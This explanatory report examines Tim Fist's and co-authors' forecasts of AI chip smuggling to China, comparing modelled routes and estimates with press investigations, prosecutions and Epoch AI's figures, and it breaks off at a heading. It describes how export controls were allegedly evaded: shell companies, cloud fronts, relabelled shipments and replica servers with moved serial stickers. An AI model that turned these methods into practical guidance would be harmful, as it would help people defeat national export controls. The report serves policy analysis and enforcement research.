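# Tim Fist's forecasts of AI chip smuggling to China and of gaps in export enforcement

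## The US chip controls and the October 2023 smuggling forecast

Tim Fist is a technology policy analyst who has written since 2023 about the smuggling of AI chips to China. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them, including the A100, H100 and B200. Since October 2022, US rules have banned the export of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. A year later, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Fist and Erich Grunewald, forecast that a concerted smuggling effort could bring thousands to tens of thousands of these chips into China each year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper.

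Fist and Grunewald attached numbers and conditions to their forecast, so readers can compare it with what reporters, prosecutors and independent researchers have since found. Smuggling here means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US rules, so it excludes Chinese companies renting chips in data centres abroad.

### The export rules since October 2022

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, explained the aim of the controls in September 2022, saying the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI (*Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS). The first chip rules followed on 7 October. They covered any chip with both at least 600 gigabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours) and a score of at least 4.8 × 10¹⁵ on a measure that multiplies peak operations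 per second by the bit length of the numbers processed (Grunewald and Aird, 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China*). The A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions with slower interconnect, and sold them legally in China.

That option lasted a year, until the US government banned the A800 and H800 too in October 2023. Grunewald and Fist (2025) say in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that this ban widened the gap between what Chinese and foreign buyers could legally obtain. The US strengthened the controls again in December 2024 and introduced the AI Diffusion Framework in early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says the framework aimed to reduce smuggling by requiring additional countries to seek licences. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

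Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, Washington will probably tighten the rules in response to recent smuggling cases, and may reverse the December 2025 relaxations. Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks.

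The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Grunewald and Aird counted about 550 full-time staff there in 2023, about 240 of them in export enforcement, and nine export control officers posted overseas. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

### How chips reach their buyers

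TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's chips. Other firms, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region, test and package them. Nvidia typically sells the finished chips to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which usually put eight in each server. The server makers then sell the servers to AI companies and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power), sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers.

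Nvidia generally deals more closely with customers who place larger orders. A cloud provider that wants thousands of chips negotiates directly with Nvidia, even if a server maker takes the purchase order. Someone who wants a few dozen can buy from a distributor with little or no contact with Nvidia. Small orders therefore get less strict vetting and pass through firms that know less about export law and their customers.

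In 2023 Nvidia needed no licence to supply controlled chips to distributors or cloud providers in most of Asia. The breach of US law came later, when a distributor sold to a company that meant to send the chips on, or when a buyer shipped them to China under a false label. Sending a chip somewhere other than its declared destination is usually called diversion. Grunewald and Aird thought large-scale diversion before the point of sale was unlikely, because Nvidia would quickly notice if a substantial share of its goods went missing.

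### Fist's first warning, June 2023

Fist studied aerospace engineering and political science at Monash University and worked for five years on AI chips and software, partly at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. Fist was a fellow at CNAS when the October 2023 forecast appeared. By June 2025, Fist held an adjunct post at CNAS and was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

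Four months before the forecast, Foreign Policy published *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), which Fist wrote with Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider. The article drew on recent press reports that blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. Small businesses were also bringing chips in through neighbouring countries. The three argued that BIS would have to become more creative if the administration wanted its controls to hold.

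They also repeated a report that 40,000 to 50,000 of the restricted chips were already in China. Grunewald and Aird cite the same range as an estimate of all the A100s in China in May 2023, note a rival estimate of 200,000, and add that most of the chips would have arrived legally before the ban. The range was not a count of smuggled chips, although it reads almost like one in context. The article is better evidence that evasion had begun than of how much there was.

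### The October 2023 forecast

Reuters had found dealers in Shenzhen with small quantities of controlled chips, and a video on a Chinese site showed someone who had apparently obtained four H100s. From this thin evidence, Fist and Grunewald guessed that the number of chips smuggled in 2023 would be in the hundreds, and plausibly in the low thousands. Independent entrepreneurs seemed to be behind the trade more than any state-backed network.

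They expected smuggling to grow because China's demand for controlled chips would rise, and so would the number sold abroad that could be diverted. As AI systems became more powerful, the Chinese state, industry and military would want them more, and building them takes large numbers of advanced chips. Iran and North Korea, they pointed out, had built nuclear programmes on smuggled dual-use goods. The gap in quality between the chips China could buy legally and those sold elsewhere would also widen, because US rules fixed a performance ceiling for sales to China while performance per dollar elsewhere was doubling roughly every two years. The world's stock of controlled chips would grow quickly, since the market was expanding by about 30 percent a year and more and more new products would exceed the ceiling.

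A frontier laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, and China would need enough for several such laboratories to keep pace. Fist and Grunewald therefore put the level of smuggling the United States could tolerate well below the needs of one laboratory, at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Their guess for 2023 was already at or slightly over that limit.

Their central judgement was that actors linked to the People's Republic could smuggle "on the order of thousands to tens of thousands" of chips a year if they set out to. They based this on a study of possible smuggling routes, a review of BIS's enforcement and exporters' compliance, and Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range of outcomes. Under various plausible assumptions, the results ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The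 top of that range would have been about 4 percent of all AI chips produced worldwide in 2025.

A range that spans three orders of magnitude is hard to prove wrong. Fist and Grunewald called the estimates highly uncertain and asked readers to take them mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible. Later evidence can really test only the narrower range, thousands to tens of thousands.

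### The two routes in the companion report

Fist led the work on *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which builds on a longer report that Grunewald and Michael Aird had published three weeks earlier at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The longer report details how smugglers might obtain chips, with a number for each step. Fist did not co-write it, but commented on it and supplied some calculations for its policy proposals.

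Grunewald and Aird estimated an 80 percent chance that anyone who wanted more than 25,000 Nvidia chips a year would have to buy modest quantities from many distributors, buy in bulk from Nvidia and the server makers, or both. They considered used chips too scarce and theft too risky. They modelled one route for each of these two ways of buying.

In the shell-company route, smugglers register many small firms in third countries. A shell company exists mostly on paper, and it might pose as an AI start-up, a trading firm or a biotech business. Each one places small orders with a distributor, relabels the chips as uncontrolled goods and re-exports them, most likely by air. For 2025 the model assumed:

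- 21 distributors, the number that Nvidia's website listed for the likely transit countries, growing by a factor of 1.7;
- a 60 percent chance that a given distributor is supplying a shell company at any time;
- three shell companies buying from each distributor, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 35;
- 100 chips a year for each shell company, with an interval of 10 to 1,000;
- a loss of about 2 percent on the way, to inspectors, damage or other black markets.

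The result was 1,500 chips, with a range from 10 to 190,000. Multiplying the central inputs gives about 6,300, roughly four times as many, and the written assumptions do not explain the difference. This discrepancy matters little in practice because the range is so wide, but it is a reason not to rely on the 1,500 figure.

The cloud-front route needs more money and planning. Smugglers set up a working cloud company with real customers and servers in rented data-centre space. The company orders chips in bulk, keeps some as cover and sends the rest to China. Grunewald and Aird assumed two such fronts operating at a time, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80 percent of them, with the same small losses in transit. This gives about 12,500 chips, fairly close to the 14,000 they reported. They thought that more than about ten fronts would attract too much scrutiny, and that each would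 keep its orders below 100,000 chips to stay out of the news.

| Estimate for 2025, if smugglers make the effort | Central figure | 95 percent interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell-company route | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13 percent |
| Cloud-front route | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33 percent |
| All things considered | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20 percent |

Given their assumptions, the forecasters were 95 percent confident that the true number would fall within each 95 percent interval. The bottom row covers every maker's advanced AI chips, not only Nvidia's, and allows for other strategies, flaws in the models and what Grunewald and Aird called a general sense that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from afar, so it is not the sum of the other two rows. They described this overall view with a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of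 high values. Its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, 150 and 200,000, or about 5,500. The same curve gives the 20 percent chance of exceeding 25,000.

They set the threshold for large-scale smuggling at 25,000 chips a year, which they acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. One estimate put the number of A100s used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about that level, and they judged that this many chips a year could sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory. The only earlier estimate they knew of, an unpublished one by Fiona Pollack, was that about 50 A100s were diverted each year, with an interval from zero to 40,000.

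Grunewald and Aird did not see cost as much of an obstacle to smuggling. They estimated that the shell-company route would add 14 percent to the price of an H100 and the cloud-front route 1.6 percent, assuming that smugglers charged only enough to break even. They also did not expect BIS to stop either route with the resources it had. An investigation into a shell company can take years, and its owners can register a new one in days. An export enforcement expert told them that a cloud front could run for years unnoticed. However, they gave a 70 percent chance that BIS would at least suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the total first passing 25,000.

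The report names ten likely transit countries: Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and India. Grunewald and Aird looked for places where a large chip order would seem normal, where the rule of law was weak or the government was not firmly aligned with the West, and where busy ports and a heavy electronics trade with China would hide a shipment. They rated both buying chips and shipping them onward as feasible in Malaysia, Singapore, the Emirates and Vietnam. The CNAS paper lists all ten countries except Saudi Arabia. Grunewald and Aird thought buying chips inside the United States and exporting them under false labels was a poorer option, because American customs and chip makers were more likely to notice.

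### The conditions, and the later figure of 12,500

All of these forecasts for future years are conditional on a concerted smuggling effort by actors linked to China, roughly unchanged resources for BIS, and no new government measures aimed at chip smuggling. Grunewald and Aird stated that they expected less smuggling than these assumptions implied. They listed seven factors that would affect whether anyone made such an attempt, from the price Chinese buyers would pay to politics inside the party state, but did not estimate the probability of one. They estimated that with all six of their recommended policies in place, including a government registry of exported chips, the chance that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled would fall from one in five to one in twenty or less.

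Grunewald and Aird used "China-linked" to mean people connected to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including those whom the state only tacitly endorses. This definition complicates any later comparison, because private dealers working purely for profit might move just as many chips without strictly meeting it.

When Grunewald and Aird published their forecast on 4 October 2023, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. The two guessed that if enough of those chips were on sale, there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s. They did not expect large-scale smuggling until Nvidia's next generation of chips arrived in 2024 or 2025. The US banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China within the month. The ban made a serious smuggling effort more likely, and likely to start sooner, but had less effect on how many chips such an effort could move.

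In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist describe their October 2023 forecast more precisely than they did at the time. They say they had given a concerted effort even odds of bringing more than 12,500 chips into China during 2024. Neither the text of the 2023 working paper nor the companion report contains this figure, and the working paper's text gives no median for 2024. The figure most likely comes from the simulation results, which the working paper presented separately, along with the code. The central inputs for the cloud-front route also multiply to 12,500, but this may be chance.

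The restated median of 12,500 chips is more than twice the companion report's 5,500. It is also for an earlier year, even though Grunewald and Aird assumed that smugglers would need until 2025 to set up their routes and that volumes would then grow. On the companion report's curve, the chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2025 is about one in three. The intervals are wide enough for the two figures to be compatible, and simulations that gave more weight to the cloud fronts, or made less allowance for practical difficulty, could easily produce the higher one. Both are far below the roughly 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist later estimated for 2024. But the 12,500 is a restatement made after reports of large-scale smuggling had appeared, so the fairer test of the forecast is the range that Fist and Grunewald put in writing in 2023, which was thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if smugglers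 made the effort.

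## Reports of large-scale smuggling in 2024 and the June 2025 estimate

The cases reporters found in 2023 involved tens of chips at a time. Most were A100s, which Chinese buyers could have stockpiled legally before the October 2022 ban. In 2024 reporters began to find brokers who handled hundreds or thousands of chips, many of them H100s. This was stronger evidence of smuggling, because the controls took effect before the H100 went on sale and Nvidia never officially shipped it to China.

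### The press investigations of 2024

In *Underground Network* (July 2024), the Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. It made direct contact with 25. Many of these said they had dozens of high-end chips to sell each month, and most promised delivery within weeks. They typically asked $32,400 for an H100, about 30 percent above the usual price. Grunewald and Aird had estimated in 2023 that the shell-company route would add 14 percent to the price if smugglers only broke even.

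Individual deals were still small. A Chinese student carried six chips home from Singapore in a suitcase and earned $100 for each. A broker in Singapore told the Journal that big orders would be "too conspicuous". The newspaper could not establish the size of the trade but reported that people believed it was relatively small. For scale, it compared a CNAS median estimate of 12,500 smuggled chips a year with worldwide sales of more than 2.6 million A100s, H100s and their weaker versions in 2023. It did not mention that the CNAS estimate assumed a concerted effort by smugglers.

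That quotation shows that the 12,500 figure was in circulation by July 2024, before the largest cases became public, so Fist and Grunewald cannot have chosen it to fit those cases.

In August the New York Times reported much larger sales. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, one trader showed the newspaper's reporters evidence of a shipment from Hong Kong to mainland China that April. The shipment contained more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, worth $103 million. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. The reporters found no evidence that the chips came directly from Nvidia.

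About a week later, The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) reported that an electric appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, 2,400 chips in all, for $120 million. The company went to a broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to set up a Malaysian shell company that hid the Chinese parent. As Grunewald and Fist retell the case, the broker also helped with a business website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips stayed there for some weeks, in case Nvidia sent someone to inspect them, and then went to China.

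This was the shell-company route much as Grunewald and Aird had described it in 2023, but on a far larger scale. They had assumed that a shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, with 1,000 as the top of their interval, and this one bought 2,400 in a single order.

The Financial Times added evidence from the rental market in September. Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The low rents suggest that A100s were plentiful in China, but many could have arrived before the ban. A Chinese start-up founder also told the Financial Times that China had more than 100,000 H100s. This was one person's guess, but if true, it would mean smuggling on a very large scale.

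In 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as PC Gamer reported in *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. This is hard to reconcile with official procurement documents, reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, in which Chinese universities and research institutes recorded buying H100s from resellers. The documents show only limited quantities, so they are stronger evidence against Nvidia's denial than for any particular estimate of the total.

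### The Singapore server case

In early 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people on suspicion of fraudulently misrepresenting where a set of AI servers would end up. The servers contained Nvidia chips and had gone to Malaysia. Prosecutors said in March that the case involved $390 million of transactions, which would buy nearly 8,000 chips at the price per chip in The Information's case. The three were still suspects when Grunewald and Fist cited the case in June. It was strong evidence that someone had moved a large number of servers under false pretences, but weaker evidence that the servers had reached China.

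Grunewald and Fist also pointed out that sales to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, more than the region's few AI companies seemed to need. That share is a poor measure of smuggling because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, Nvidia says that customers used Singapore for billing and that chips shipped there brought in less than 2 percent of its revenue.

### What Fist said in spring 2025

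Fist was now at the Institute for Progress. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), prepared for a House science subcommittee hearing on 8 April, Fist wrote that the export controls had "gaps and flaws" but were the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China matching the United States in AI. The testimony is mostly about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and American research policy, and its main text gives no figure for smuggling.

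The Institute for Progress used stronger language that month in *The H20 Problem*. It argued that the United States had no effective oversight of chips after export, and that "virtually unchecked" smuggling networks had developed as a result. Its evidence for the networks was the three press investigations of summer 2024.

In an interview on 16 April, Fist apparently put the total at around 100,000 controlled chips smuggled in 2024, with over 20,000 in some individual cases. These figures come from TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), which is a written summary of the interview, not a transcript. The total is in line with the estimate that Fist and Grunewald published two months later, but the figure for individual cases is much higher than the largest single transaction they cite in their method, which is 4,800 chips.

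A month later Fist discussed American plans to export 500,000 chips a year to the United Arab Emirates. He was cautiously supportive but thought the guardrails against diversion were weak, according to TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025). Buyers could resell chips into China or rent them to Chinese customers. The Emirati technology group G42 would receive about 125,000 of the chips each year, roughly as many as Fist thought smugglers had moved in 2024.

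### The four arguments in the June 2025 paper

Grunewald and Fist published their new estimate through CNAS on 11 June 2025. They wrote that direct evidence was scarce because chip companies have little legal incentive to find out where their products end up, and BIS has few people to investigate. Outside researchers had traced American chips to Russian weapons used in Ukraine, but only because Ukrainian soldiers captured the weapons, and nobody in China has a comparable reason to expose smuggling. Grunewald and Fist therefore relied on four indirect arguments.

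They first cited Chinese firms' long record of evading American export rules and the rise in shipments of US chips from China to Russia, from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. They then argued that Chinese firms had an incentive to smuggle. The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for AI training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell in China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip. Only two of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was known had used Chinese chips. This evidence makes smuggling likely but gives almost no indication of how many chips were involved.

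The press reports are more direct evidence of how many chips were smuggled. Grunewald and Fist took them as a sign that the concerted effort they forecast in 2023 was under way, and Epoch AI, a research group, has since written that the forecast of larger-scale smuggling "appears to have been borne out". But most of the people in the reports were brokers working for profit, so the reports are better evidence of a large market than of a campaign directed by the Chinese state. Grunewald and Fist also wrote in their summary that six news outlets had reported evidence "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips". The individual orders they describe are in the thousands, and the higher totals depend on extrapolation or on guesses such as the start-up founder's.

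Fist had posted in April 2024 about the results of a search for "H100" on the Chinese site Baidu. For the paper's fourth argument, Grunewald and Fist ran automated searches for H100 and H200 products on the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, then checked each result by hand. They found 132 listings in China, 57 for servers and 75 for individual chips. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for sellers of individual chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated from the listings that the total stock was around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

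Multiplying those averages by all 132 listings gives 98,400, so the total seems to assume that sellers who gave no figure held as much as those who did. Sellers with large stocks may have been more willing to advertise them, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips. Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and warned that some listings were likely to be fake. They also thought the biggest sales would never appear on such sites. They treated the search mainly as evidence that a market existed, and it can't support much more than that.

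### How the estimate of 140,000 depends on sales per vendor

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought a median of about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They again used Monte Carlo simulations of the shell-company and cloud-front routes, this time with inputs based on the press reports and their own search. They described the result as an extrapolation from known cases.

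The shell-company calculation has two main inputs, the number of vendors selling controlled chips into China and the average number of chips each vendor sells. The Journal had found about 70 vendors, and Grunewald and Fist's own search found a similar number. They assumed the true figure could be half or double this, and set a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150. For average sales per vendor, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

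The arithmetic in the rest of this passage is the writer's own simplified check, not the simulation itself. For ranges this wide, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends) is a reasonable midpoint. It gives about 75 vendors, each selling about 130 chips a month. Together they would sell roughly 118,000 chips in a year, which is most of the published median.

| Chips per vendor per month | Basis | Chips per year from about 75 vendors |
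|---|---|---|
| 17 | Average across press reports, about 200 a year | 15,000 |
| 30 | An example of the "dozens" that sellers told the Journal they had | 27,000 |
| 130 | Geometric midpoint of the model's range | 118,000 |
| 1,000 | Top of the model's range | 900,000 |

The lowest value in the model's range is 17 chips a month, or about 200 a year, which matches the average Grunewald and Fist drew from the press reports. Their midpoint is nearly eight times higher. If they had used the reported average as the midpoint, the model would have estimated about 15,000 chips smuggled through shell companies, close to their earlier forecast of 12,500.

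They gave several reasons for allowing so much more. Reporters had found single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers described typical monthly orders in the hundreds. A few large dealers can account for most of the volume in a market like this, and larger, more professional operations might have gone unreported. They also accepted that reporters are more likely to notice big orders than small ones, so a typical vendor probably sells much less than the reported cases suggest.

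The total of 15,000 looks too low. The three large transactions total 9,200 chips, which would leave very little for everyone else if they all took place in 2024. But the reports do not show that the average vendor sold 130 chips a month rather than, say, 40, which would give a total of about 36,000. The headline figure depends more on this judgement about average sales than on anything reporters or the two researchers counted.

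The central inputs of the 2023 model implied about 64 shell companies, close to the new model's 75 vendors, although the two are not quite the same kind of business. The big change was in volume, from 100 chips a year per shell company to nearly 1,600 per vendor.

### The cloud-front route and the weights

Grunewald and Fist assumed that the cloud-front route involved one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year.

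This route had only a small effect on the final estimate. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the shell-company route on a large scale in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that they used both. They assigned the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong, which they represented with random noise. They chose these weights because nearly all the press reports described shell companies and small dealers. In Grunewald and Aird's 2023 model, the cloud fronts were the larger source of chips.

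Press coverage is an uncertain guide here because a cloud company that buys directly from server makers does not need to advertise and is harder for reporters to find than a dealer on Taobao. If such companies were common, the weights would make the estimate too low. But Grunewald and Fist expected their model to understate the difficulties of smuggling, because they had concentrated on ways it could succeed.

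### Share of China's new computing capacity

Grunewald and Fist also estimated how much of the AI computing capacity China acquired in 2024 came from smuggled chips. They put the share at 10 percent for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent, and 6 percent for inference (running trained models), with a range of 1 to 30 percent. The other sources they counted were about a million H20s that Nvidia had sold legally and Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

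The inference share is lower because they assumed the H20 would reach 80 percent of its theoretical speed in inference and the H100 only 12 percent. For training, they assumed 60 percent for the H20 and 40 percent for the H100. The Huawei figure is also uncertain because it includes 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips that the company could make from parts produced by TSMC. If Huawei had not yet assembled many of these by the end of 2024, smuggled chips made up a larger share of the capacity that China could use that year.

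### How the number was stated and repeated

Grunewald and Fist were inconsistent about their confidence. Early in the paper they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips" entered China in 2024, but four pages later they called it "more likely than not" that the number was over 100,000. Only the second wording fits their model, which has a median not far above 100,000 and a range that starts at 10,000.

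CNAS's press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), gave both the median estimate and the range, which went as low as 10,000 chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require location checks on exported chips, later left out the range. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* stated that an "estimated 140,000 advanced AI chips" worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024.

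## Prosecutions and independent estimates since mid-2025, compared with the forecast

When Grunewald and Fist published their estimate in June 2025, the best evidence of large-scale smuggling was what brokers had told reporters. Prosecutors have since described a single scheme far larger than any in those reports. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stopped denying that smuggling was happening.

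### Sales in China during the H20 ban

The Financial Times found that dealers in China sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips while the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025. One seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth. The newspaper described Nvidia's B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on this market. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), converts the sales total into about 24,000 chips, nearly twice what Grunewald and Fist say they had forecast for all of 2024.

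Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so Chinese courts are unlikely to test these figures. The evidence that courts can test comes from the point where the chips leave legitimate supply chains.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution became public in March 2026, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused three people of diverting an American manufacturer's servers to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Liaw co-founded Supermicro.

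Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say most went to China. The only shipments to China they put a value on are those from late April to mid-May 2025, worth at least $510 million. To get through inspections, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

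Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One count, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the charges announced in March. A judge will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

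The buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At that rate, $510 million would have bought about 16,000, or somewhat fewer if most were expensive B200s. If the charge is true, this one scheme delivered about three times as many chips in three weeks as the companion report's central estimate for all of 2025. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the same month that CNAS published the forecast and the United States banned the A800 and H800.

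The other American cases are mostly much smaller. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, they allege that Nvidia's markings were removed from the goods at a warehouse and replaced with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In one case, the government suffered a setback when the court excluded key evidence.

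### Megaspeed and the cases in Singapore and Taiwan

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. That business is generally legal. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also shipped some of its chips into China, but the company denies it.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since 2023. Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but Grunewald notes that the company has not said how many it found there.

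The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). As of 11 November nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

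A larger and less certain claim is that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Two people who know her told this to The Information. It is unclear how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) reports that Bloomberg separately found evidence of a network of Chinese companies smuggling Nvidia chips, with her at its centre.

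US officials also suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, at least one large operation would fit the 2023 forecast's definition of "China-linked", unlike the brokers in the 2024 press reports.

In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 chips worth $250 million to Aperia and 5,600 chips worth $140 million to a second accused, Li Ming. The two values add up to the $390 million that Singapore prosecutors named in March 2025. Epoch AI's chip count is about twice what it would be at the black-market price in The Information's case, because it uses manufacturers' prices.

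Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is only about 600 chips, but the accused include someone inside Nvidia, whereas the 2023 models assumed that smugglers would need to deceive the company.

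### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, because a B200 has more than twice that capacity. The estimate combines two simulations of the same total, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

The diversion model starts from a list of alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then scales the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that reporters and investigators have found about 25 percent of the total. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

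The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a simplified calculation shows. With the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases at the middle of their ranges, the list totals about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports and dividing by a 25 percent detection rate gives about 610,000, fairly close to the published median. A 10 percent rate would give 1.5 million, and an 80 percent rate only 190,000. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, since there is no measured rate for chips.

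The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by their average sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combined the two models into a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's computing capacity. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

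The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and its general range for sales per vendor from Grunewald and Fist, who also commented on a draft, so its resale figure for 2024 was likely to be close to theirs. The diversion model does not use those inputs, which makes it a better check on the CNAS estimate. However, its result could have been far from the resale figure with a different guess at the detection rate.

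### Trade records

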